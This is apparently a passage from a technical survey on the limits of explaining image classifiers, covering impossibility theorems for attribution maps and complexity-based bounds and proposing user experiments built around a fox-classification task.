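| 1 | 5 |
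| 5 | 224 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 210 million |

Bilodeau and colleagues put the figure for ten pixels at roughly 20,000 queries. This is too low for some models, because the formula assumes that the combinations of pixel values that produce a response lie well inside the range tested. If they are in one corner of that range, random changes hit them about 1,000 times less often, and the figure rises to about 22 million.

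Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Real networks may be far easier to test. But the user still has to know which pixels to ask about, so direct queries are better for checking a suspected cue, such as a watermark, than for finding an unsuspected one.

### How much masking can reveal

LIME and the usual approximation of SHAP query the model repeatedly, hiding random parts of the image each time. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask in *The Query Channel* how many queries any such method needs. They treat the unknown explanation as a message and each model output as a noisy signal that carries a little information about it.

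Suppose exactly $k$ of the $d$ regions in an image matter. Naming them means picking one set out of all the possible sets of that size, which takes

$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

bits of information. One masked image can supply only a limited amount, called the capacity $C$. If the network's output is a sum of the importances of the visible regions plus random noise, a query supplies

$$\frac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance of the sum}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right)$$

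bits. The table compares two ways of dividing an image in which five regions matter. It assumes 0.1 bit per query, which corresponds to a signal with about 15 per cent of the variance of the noise.

| Regions in the image | Possible sets of five | Bits needed | Queries at 0.1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 million | 21 | about 210 |
| 196 (a 14 by 14 grid) | 2.3 billion | 31 | about 310 |

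Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if a method needs more bits per query than the capacity, its probability of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem grows. This holds for any choice of masks and any amount of computation. Below the capacity, the probability that a search through all possible sets finds the right one approaches 1. Both results are for large numbers of queries, so the figures in the table are only approximate cut-offs.

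In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, the exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the predicted number of queries. The regression procedures that LIME and SHAP use needed more. Some failures of LIME and SHAP are therefore incidental: a better algorithm could extract the answer from the same outputs.

Karakaya and Ercetin also used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that added up the brightness of the face. With 800 queries, a map with about 60 regions located the face, but a map of about 10,000 individual pixels didn't. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers made their maps with an ordinary regression on all the regions, which generally needs at least as many queries as regions, whatever the capacity.

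The theorem is also harder to apply to an ordinary image classifier than to this artificial model. A trained network normally gives the same output every time it sees the same masked image, so there is little real noise. Most of what the theory treats as noise comes from interactions between regions, as when an ear matters only if the muzzle is visible. Karakaya and Ercetin model these interactions as random and say that this gives a lower bound on the capacity, but an impossibility result needs an upper bound. A method that modelled the interactions might therefore get more information from each query than the theory allows.

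Even where the assumptions hold, the user can avoid the limit by making more queries or using coarser regions. Going from 50 regions to 196 raises the minimum number of queries by only about half. Methods that use the network's internals, such as Grad-CAM, aren't restricted to masked outputs.

### Rankings that must hold for every retrained model

The next theorem involves several models. When two features carry almost the same information, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well. Retraining it from a different random starting point may change which one it uses. Equally good models can therefore rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

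Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- It places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance (faithful).
- It stays the same for every retrained model (stable).
- It decides every pair, without ties (complete, in a different sense from the completeness of SHAP).

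The four-line proof assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. Suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must place one of the features above the other, say income above debt in a credit model. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model. But some model gives debt more importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

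Their experiments suggest that this happens often. They trained 50 tree-based models on 30 features from a breast cancer dataset. Two of the features, a perimeter and an area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48 per cent of the comparisons between models. With 20 neural networks, 87 per cent of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. Little of this came from randomness in SHAP. When the researchers recomputed the scores for one fixed network, only 11 per cent of the pairs changed order that often.

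The solution is to average the importances over many trained models and allow ties. If two features are interchangeable, their averages converge and the method reports them as equal. If one is slightly more important, averaging over enough models will reveal the difference, but this may take a lot of training. For the perimeter and the area, the researchers' formula requires about 120 models. With averages over 25 models, the order still flipped in 30 per cent of comparisons. It never flipped with 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was presumably only one average to compute.

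An average over 120 models describes what training tends to produce, but someone checking a particular classifier wants to know what that classifier does. If only one model matters, the user can drop the stability requirement, and the theorem no longer rules out a faithful and complete ranking.

The theorem also applies to explanations other than attribution scores, because no single description, whether it consists of numbers, concepts or sentences, can be faithful to two models that work differently. For photographs, the loss from accepting ties may be small. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but a person reading a heatmap seldom needs to know which of two neighbours matters more.

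### Other properties that conflict

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a conflict that covers every map with one number per input feature. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is linear within each one. Srinivas and Fleuret want the map to depend only on the linear function that applies in the image's region. They also want completeness, in the broad sense that the map and the image together determine the output. A linear function of $D$ features has $D$ weights and one constant, but a map has only $D$ numbers, so something has to be left out. (The argument must exclude maps that hide the constant in the later decimals of the other numbers, which nobody could read as importances anyway.)

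Integrated Gradients keeps completeness and gives up the other property. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a reference input of $(0, 0)$, the method gives these importances:

| Input | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
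| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The formula $3x_1 + x_2$ applies at all three inputs, so the output there is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Yet either feature can get the higher attribution score, because the path from the reference input crosses the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight.

Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to assign importance to the constants inside the network as well as to the pixels. For a ReLU network with constants $b$, the two parts add up exactly to the output:

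$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

The full explanation then has many more numbers than the image has pixels. To draw it as a heatmap, they combine the extra numbers into scores for each pixel, which makes the result approximate again.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. An explanation provides recourse if it shows a person who wants to change a decision about them a direction that leads to a better outcome within the distance they can move. Robustness means that a tiny change in the input doesn't make the explanation change abruptly.

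A quadratic model shows why a continuous explanation can't always tell people which way to move. Suppose a system accepts anyone with $x^2 \ge 1$, and people can change $x$ by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 can succeed only by moving up, and someone at −0.1 only by moving down. An explanation that gives the right direction on both sides is positive just above 0 and negative just below it, so if it is continuous, it must be zero at 0. An explanation of zero gives no direction, even though a person at 0 can succeed by moving either way.

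Fokkema and colleagues give a similar example with pictures. An automatic check accepts a portrait only if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. The map should show that brightening the person would help if they are slightly brighter than the background, and that darkening them would help if they are slightly darker, even though the two portraits look almost the same.

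The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, since the difference between the original image and the altered one is a kind of map. One way around the theorem is to show several maps when several changes would work. Another is to restrict the model, for example to linear functions. A user could also give up robustness, which loses little in these examples because an explanation is correct to change abruptly when the right advice does.

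Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a "no free lunch" theorem for methods such as LIME, which approximate a model $f$ near one input with a simpler model from a class $\mathcal{G}$. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error, over the whole input space, of the model in $\mathcal{G}$ that best approximates $f$. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of the input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

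For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the simple models be straight lines. The best line for the whole range is the constant 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5. The constant 0 is a better explanation near $x = 0$, where its error is at most 0.01 for $x$ within 0.1 of zero, but it is off by 1 at $x = 1$. The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the model. Users can avoid the problem by applying an explanation only in the neighbourhood it was built for, or by explaining a model that is simple enough for $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ to be small. This limit is much milder than the one Bilodeau and colleagues prove, which applies within the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

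### Why the theorems don't explain the fox result

Only one of the six attribution methods in the fox experiment, Integrated Gradients, is complete and linear for ordinary networks. Occlusion is the only one that works by masking. The theorem about retrained models does not apply to the experiment, because everyone who did the fox task studied the same network. The conflict that Srinivas and Fleuret found applies to all six kinds of map, but it applies equally on the other two tasks.

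It is hard to explain the failure with these theorems because their conditions don't distinguish foxes from leaves or huskies, yet maps helped people on two of the three tasks. Even Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed, because people looking at leaves may only have needed to know where to look.

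That theorem also assumes a reader who can apply any decision rule, however complicated, but sees only one map. Participants in the fox task couldn't do complicated calculations, but they saw 15 photographs with their maps and the network's answers. Fel's theorem about signed maps implies that a complete collection of maps can reveal what one map can't, but none of the impossibility theorems establishes how many maps a person would need.

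None of these theorems includes a measure of how similar two classes look. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what happens when a feature such as a pixel's brightness goes up or down. An ear's shape is a pattern across many pixels, and making the ear rounder brightens some and darkens others. An impossibility theorem for the fox task would have to limit how well someone can predict which of two class scores will be higher for a new photograph, after studying a given number of maps that highlight the same body parts in both classes.

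## Theorems about any short explanation of a complex model

The theorems about attribution scores don't show whether another kind of explanation, such as a sentence or a set of concepts, could make the fox classifier predictable. A full copy of the network would be perfectly faithful but too long for anyone to use.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates how long a person would take to read all of a model's weights. A person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits of text in a year. A language model with 1 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, takes up 16 billion bits and would take four years to read. By the same arithmetic, the ResNet-50 in the fox task, with about 25.6 million weights of 32 bits each, would take about ten weeks. Memorising the weights would be harder still, since the record for reciting pi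 from memory is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

An explanation too long for anyone to finish reading is useless, so a proof that no short explanation exists also proves that no understandable one does. Length is also much easier to define mathematically than understanding, though a short explanation can still make no sense to anyone.

### A much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

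The length of an explanation depends on how well someone writes it. If a text repeats "01" a million times, it has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by counting only the shortest program. For a function $g$, such as a classifier, it is

$$K(g) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } g(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\},$$

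where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. The choice of programming language changes this number by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with the help of a translator of fixed length.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Shrisha Rao, 2025; a different Rao from the one behind the DiFull test) treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates the model $f$. Under this definition, a heatmap is an explanation only if it comes with a rule for predicting the model's outputs. The paper proves that if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where the constant $c$ depends only on the programming language, then $f$ and $g$ give different outputs for at least one input.

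To prove this, suppose $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ would be no greater than $K(g)$. This contradicts the assumption that $g$ is simpler.

The theorem holds for every model and every kind of explanation, but it guarantees only that the explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of these images look like static. An explanation that is right about every photograph and wrong about one image of static is therefore consistent with the theorem.

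Rao derives a trade-off between error and length from this result. Let $\varepsilon_f(k)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve, where $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. If $k < K(f) - c$, then

$$\varepsilon_f(k) \ge \min_{x,\; y \ne f(x)} d\big(f(x), y\big).$$

Until an explanation is about as long as the shortest program for the model, its worst-case error is at least as large as the smallest possible mistake. If every wrong label counts as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 1. If the output is a score that can take any value, mistakes can be arbitrarily small, so the bound is zero.

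Worst-case error can obscure most of the improvement from a longer explanation. For example, a model with about a million possible inputs ($2^{20}$) might answer A or B by following a one-line rule on all but 1,000 inputs scattered at random.

| Explanation | Bits needed beyond the rule | Share of inputs wrong | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| The rule and a list of 500 exceptions | about 6,200 | 0.05% | 1 |
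| The rule and a list of all exceptions | about 11,500 | 0% | 0 |

Most people would choose the rule alone, which is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Rao's bound doesn't limit the average error, so it gives no reason to reject that choice.

Rao also considers scores that change no more than $L$ times as fast as the input. One can explain such a score approximately by dividing the input space into small cells and writing down one value per cell. With two inputs between 0 and 1, $L = 1$ and a permitted error of 0.1, 64 cells are enough. With ten inputs, the same method needs about a trillion. This shows that a long explanation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, so it doesn't establish Rao's conclusion that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain. Rao also gives a theorem with a minimum error for every such score. It can't be right as stated, because a constant score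 meets the condition and a single number explains it perfectly.

### A trade-off between performance, length and faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang prove a result that also takes the AI's task into account. They show that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can interpret its explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They define a completely faithful explanation as one from which a fixed program can compute the AI's probability for every possible output, to any precision. Let $Q(Y \mid X)$ be the probability that the AI gives to the correct output $Y$ for the input $X$, and let $\ell(e_X)$ be the length in bits of the explanation for that input. The result is

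$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e_X) + 2\log_2(\ell(e_X) + 1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c.$$

The first term is the expected log perplexity, which is low when the AI gives high probabilities to the correct outputs. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the output given the input. Suzuki and Wang use its average to measure the environment's complexity. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

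The inequality follows from a compression argument. With the explanation, one can compute the AI's probabilities and use them to write the correct output in a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for $Y$ takes about $-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)$ bits. The explanation, a marker for where it ends, and the codeword together form a program that produces $Y$ from $X$, so their total length is at least that of the shortest such program. The marker accounts for the extra logarithm.

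Suppose a language model has memorised a novel and recites it when given the title. If the shortest program that prints the novel from its title has a million bits, and the model gives the right text a probability near 1, then a completely faithful explanation of this one response needs about a million bits, or about 140,000 characters at seven bits each. In effect, the explanation has to contain a compressed copy of the novel. A model that had never learned the novel would give the text a tiny probability, and the inequality would allow a short explanation.

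Someone who asked why the model produced this text would probably accept "it is reciting a novel from its training data". That explanation is short and true, but it isn't completely faithful, because nobody could reconstruct the text from it. Suzuki and Wang recommend explanations of this kind. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that rules for governing AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete. They leave open how long a mostly faithful explanation must be.

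### Why the trade-off hardly restricts image classifiers

The bound can't force an explanation to be much longer than the output, since a program can always contain the output itself. It could require very long explanations of generated images or long texts, but not of a single label. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so apart from the constant, an explanation of two characters would satisfy the inequality. The bound thus places practically no limit on explanations of why a network labelled one photograph "red fox".

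The compression argument becomes stronger when applied to many pictures at once. If a network had memorised arbitrary labels for 1.2 million training pictures, a completely faithful explanation of it would need about 12 million bits, or 26 hours' reading at Suzuki and Wang's rate. Real labels mostly follow from what is in the picture, so the explanation could be far shorter. The mislabelled "kit fox" pictures may be an exception, because a full explanation of a network that has memorised arbitrary labels has to include those labels.

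For the two fox classes alone, the bound is tiny. They have about 2,400 training pictures between them, so even an arbitrary assignment of each picture to "kit fox" or "red fox" would take only 2,400 bits, fewer than a paragraph of text. But nobody could learn 2,400 unrelated answers in the few minutes that participants had. People run into difficulty long before these theorems impose a limit, because they need a pattern they can recognise in a new picture as well as a short text.

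### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long it takes to find or use an explanation, so a short explanation may exist that no one can find. Researchers have studied this problem mainly for explanations with exact guarantees, such as the two kinds that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) analyse in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

A sufficient reason is a set $S$ of features that settles the model's answer whatever the other features are. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the answer if someone alters them. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, the conditions are

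$$\text{sufficient: } \forall z,\; f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x), \qquad \text{contrastive: } \exists z,\; f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \ne f(x).$$

For example, suppose a model answers yes if $x_3$ is 1 or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, $x_3$ alone is a sufficient reason, and so are $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. Changing $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0 changes the answer to no, so they form a contrastive reason. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations helped people predict a model better than additive importance scores did.

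Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which is a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows such a method, and none exists unless P = NP. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

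Neural networks are harder still. A picture divided into a 14 by 14 grid has about $10^{59}$ possible sets of patches. To confirm that even one of them is sufficient, a method has to show that no way of filling in the other patches would change the label. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that multilayer networks are the hardest case for a broad range of such questions, because any circuit of logic gates can be rewritten as one without becoming much larger.

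Bassan and colleagues find that a single decision is harder to explain than a model's general behaviour when the explanation is a softer kind of sufficient reason. This kind has to preserve the answer only with a given probability when the other features vary at random. The model in the next table has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and answers no only for the input $(1, 0)$. The table shows how likely the answer is to stay the same when some of the features are fixed.

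| Features fixed | For the input (1, 1) | Average over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the input $(1, 1)$, fixing $x_1$ makes the answer less certain than fixing nothing. A search for a small set therefore can't rely on the probability falling steadily as it drops features. Averaged over all inputs, the probability never falls when another feature is fixed, so a method can drop features one at a time until it can't drop any more. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if the average is taken over a fixed set of examples. Finding such a set for a single decision remains NP-hard.

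For photographs, the easier task is probably the less useful one, because a fixed set of pixel positions explains little about how a network classifies foxes when the ears appear in a different place in each picture.

Similar difficulties arise when researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines the popular idea that artificial networks are easy to reverse-engineer because researchers can observe and alter every part of them. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij) proves that finding the circuit behind a behaviour is inherently resource-intensive, even with a complete map of the network and full freedom to experiment on it.

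These are worst-case results. Unless P = NP, no fast method finds the best explanation for every network, but finding it for a particular trained network may be much easier. Researchers can also settle for an explanation that isn't the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy circuit of six parts whose output always equals its second input. The paper distinguishes four degrees of minimality, and all the reduced circuits in the table still compute the right output.

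| Degree of minimality | What would break the circuit | Parts kept in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works at all | 1 |

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes quasi-minimal circuits, which can be found with a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For a network with a million parts, finding one takes on the order of 20 checks, while the standard search for a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of a trillion.

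Hadad and colleagues also used software that proves properties of networks to find circuits in several vision models. The output of these circuits provably stays close to the full model's for every image within a small distance of the chosen images. Circuits found by testing sample images had no such guarantee, and tiny changes to an image could make them stop matching the model. So exact guarantees are possible for limited regions of the input space, at least in the standard models that researchers use to test such software. However, someone still has to work out what the parts of a circuit do, since it is itself a smaller network.

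### Several mechanisms can fit the same network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by identifying the algorithm it carries out and where each step happens. This assumes that there is a single such account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of their networks computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler operations can be combined in many ways to compute it. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second is false, or the reverse. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

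The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing their activity affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

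The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, possibly because this forces it to use its neurons more efficiently, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

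Some of these explanations may pass only because the tests are lenient. A circuit can work after the rest of the network is removed even if the full network doesn't rely on it. A stricter test would also measure what the removed parts contribute. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this sort, but they found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

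In the impossibility theorem about retrained models, the explanations conflict because the models do. Here, the conflicting explanations describe a single network, which is a problem for the idea of faithfulness because it assumes there is a fact about what the model relies on. The conflict need not stop people from predicting the model, since every valid circuit and algorithm gives the right XOR output. The choice of explanation matters more to someone who wants to change the network or find out whether it would behave differently under other conditions.

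### Questions about one decision or one kind of error

None of the length theorems requires an explanation of a single decision to be long. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input is at least as accurate as the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere. This follows because an explanation that works everywhere also works near that input. For a single picture that the model labels "red fox", the function that always returns "red fox" is perfectly faithful and takes a few bits to write down, but it doesn't help anyone understand the decision.

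Most useful questions concern more than one picture but not every possible input. For the fox task, a rule that was right for 75 per cent of the pictures would have been a great success, even if it ignored the other 998 classes.

Showing that the fox classifier has an intrinsic limit would require a proof that every such rule is too complicated for people to learn. Existing theorems don't provide one, and it would be difficult to construct using Kolmogorov complexity, because failing to find a short rule doesn't show that none exists. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a given set of axioms can't establish that any particular object's complexity exceeds a certain fixed size. A proof would be more realistic for a restricted kind of explanation, such as decision trees over a fixed list of visual features.

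### The turn from complete to partial accounts

Some of the largest interpretability teams now aim for partial explanations. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now focuses on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

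Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Researchers need to investigate cases where models have behaved badly, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs reveals less. A complete account has also proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

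*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve specific problems. Both teams are following the kind of advice Suzuki and Wang give, but their decisions are not evidence that complete accounts are impossible. A team might make the same choice because a complete account would take too long or other work is more urgent.

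Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are interpretable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. If the hypothesis is right, a complete description of a network would still be very long, but researchers could more easily find the few neurons that matter for a particular question.

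## Experiments that would separate intrinsic from incidental limits

Attribution maps may have failed on the foxes because the classifier follows no rule that people can learn, because the maps misrepresented the classifier, because the two classes look too alike, or because 15 pictures are too few. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. The table describes six ways to do so.

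| Experiment | Result that favours an incidental limit | Result that favours an intrinsic limit of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people the best available rule for the fox classifier | They still can't predict its answers, so the task is at fault | They predict its answers well, although people with maps can't |
| Test many pairs of classes with one network | Maps help with some pairs that look very alike | The benefit shrinks to nothing as the classes get more alike |
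| Show people a map that is known to be correct | They work out for themselves what matters at the highlighted place | They succeed only when the place alone gives the answer, or when someone names the property |
| Combine two kinds of network with maps and concepts | Maps help once the network is more like people | Concepts help with both networks and maps with neither |
| Train a program to learn from the maps | It learns much more with maps than without | It learns nothing extra from them |
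| Train people for longer, or test experts | The benefit of maps appears or grows | Maps still don't help, but naming the property does |

### Telling people the best available rule

Researchers have to find a rule for the fox classifier before they can teach it to people. They could collect several thousand fox photographs, record the network's answers, and describe each photograph by a fixed list of visible features, such as ear length, coat colour, pose and background. A program could then search for the short decision tree that best predicts the network's answers on new photographs, half of which the network misclassifies. One group of participants would learn this tree in plain words and take the usual test.

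Suppose the tree predicts 80 per cent of the answers. If people who know its rule also score about 80 per cent, the task is solvable, and a score of 60 per cent with maps means that people could have learned something the maps didn't show them. If people who know the rule stay near 60 per cent, they can't see the features or can't apply the rule in time, and a heatmap shouldn't be expected to help them do better. If even the best tree predicts only 62 per cent, either the classifier has no simple rule or the list of features is incomplete, and researchers should pick another pair of classes.

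Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend that before any study with people, researchers calculate how much better an ideal user of the input could do than someone who ignores it. For the foxes this ceiling is too high, because the network's answer depends only on the picture, so an ideal user would always be right, however complicated the network is. The performance of a group that knows the rule gives a ceiling that people can reach.

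Such a group would also have helped in the line-graph experiment. Baer and colleagues point out that the random wiggles sometimes hid the peak or valley, so even someone who knew the rule might not have scored 100 per cent. But 23 of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps scored at least 80 per cent, so the graphs were readable enough, and the others probably never learned to use the heatmap.

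### Many pairs of classes under one network

The evidence that attribution maps fail on similar classes comes from three tasks that also differed in their networks and pictures. A better test would use one network, one procedure and perhaps 24 pairs of ImageNet classes, ranging from very different to nearly identical. For each pair, one group of participants would see the maps and another would not, and researchers would plot the gain from maps against the similarity of the highlighted regions. A correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant with three pairs, but only about 0.40 with 24.

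The experiment needs the network to be wrong on half the pictures, but it hardly ever confuses a fire engine with a banana. Networks also confuse classes that appear in the same photograph, such as a desk and a computer keyboard, and these pairs would provide enough errors without looking alike. A map can show which of the two objects the network responded to, so the conjecture that maps show only where to look predicts that maps would help a lot with these pairs.

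Look-alike classes may also have more complicated rules. Researchers could therefore measure, for every pair, how well the best short decision tree predicts the network, and include this in the analysis:

$$\text{gain} = a + b \times \text{similarity} + c \times \text{accuracy of the best short rule}$$

If $b$ is clearly negative, similarity matters even among pairs whose rules are equally simple. If $b$ is close to zero once the rule's accuracy is included, the problem was probably the rule's complexity.

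With 30 people per group, the experiment would need 1,440 usable participants. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and kept about 63 per cent of them, so at those rates paying participants would cost roughly $3,200. The gain for any one pair would be uncertain by more than 5 points, but the estimate of the trend would use all 24 pairs.

### A map that is known to be correct

Testing the conjecture directly requires a classifier with a known reason and a map that is certainly right. Researchers could generate pictures of invented animals and set the classifier's weights by hand, since a trained network may ignore a planted cue. They would build two versions:

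- **Location is enough.** The classifier answers A if the animal has a stripe on its neck and B if the stripe is on its tail. A correct map highlights the neck or the tail.
- **Location is not enough.** The classifier answers A if the ear is pointed and B if it is round. A correct map highlights the same ear region either way.

For each version, one group would get no explanation, a second would get the map, and a third would get the map and the name of the property, such as "the shape of the tip". If maps have the suspected limit, the map alone will help with the stripe but not with the ear, unless the property is also named.

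A map could still help with the ear by narrowing the search to its properties. Suppose the animals vary in 200 visible properties, each with two equally likely values, and only one determines the answer. The probability that a wrong property matches the answers to $n$ pictures by chance, in one direction or the other, is $2^{1-n}$. If ten of the properties belong to the ear, the expected number of wrong properties that still fit is as follows.

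| Pictures studied | Without a map | With a map of the ear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.4 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

After 15 pictures, a perfect reasoner would hardly need the map, but people might. They can't keep track of 200 properties, though they may manage ten. The experiment would test the limits of people's attention and memory rather than whether the pictures contain the answer. Researchers could vary the number of properties in the highlighted region to find the point at which a correct map stops helping.

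*Two4Two* (2021) describes existing software for such experiments. The software generates pictures with planted biases designed to be important to the model but hard to notice from the pictures alone. The biases need to be hard to notice because an explanation can't show a benefit if everyone finds the model's rule without it.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people shown concept-based explanations of generated pictures did worse than people who only compared pictures and predictions, although counterfactual images helped with some attributes. An automatic method for conveying "what" information can therefore fail because of problems specific to that method, so stating the property in words would be safer.

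### Ordinary and human-aligned networks

To find out whether an explanation fails because of the network or the map, researchers have to vary both. They could compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a harmonized one, explaining each network to some participants with maps and to others with concepts. They would recruit all participants at the same time and assign them to groups at random, unlike in the CRAFT experiment.

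The two networks make different mistakes, but researchers could use only pictures on which both give the same answer. People without explanations would then see the same material for either network, so one no-explanation group would be enough, and any difference between the two map groups would have to come from the maps. The table shows possible results, with invented accuracies in per cent.

| Group | The network is at fault | Maps are at fault | Both are at fault | Nothing helps |
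|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary network, maps | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary network, concepts | 60 | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmonized network, maps | 72 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmonized network, concepts | 72 | 72 | 72 | 60 |

The last column would be uninformative without another group that knows the best available rule. Restricting the pictures also has a drawback, because it excludes those on which harmonization changed the answer. When two networks both classify a picture labeled "kit fox" as a red fox, the label is often wrong, so a zoologist would have to check the labels before anyone could say that half the answers were errors.

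### Machine readers

A machine reader is a program that learns to predict the classifier's output from the same pictures, answers and maps that people see. Boredom doesn't affect its performance, and it can show whether the maps contain information that people fail to use.

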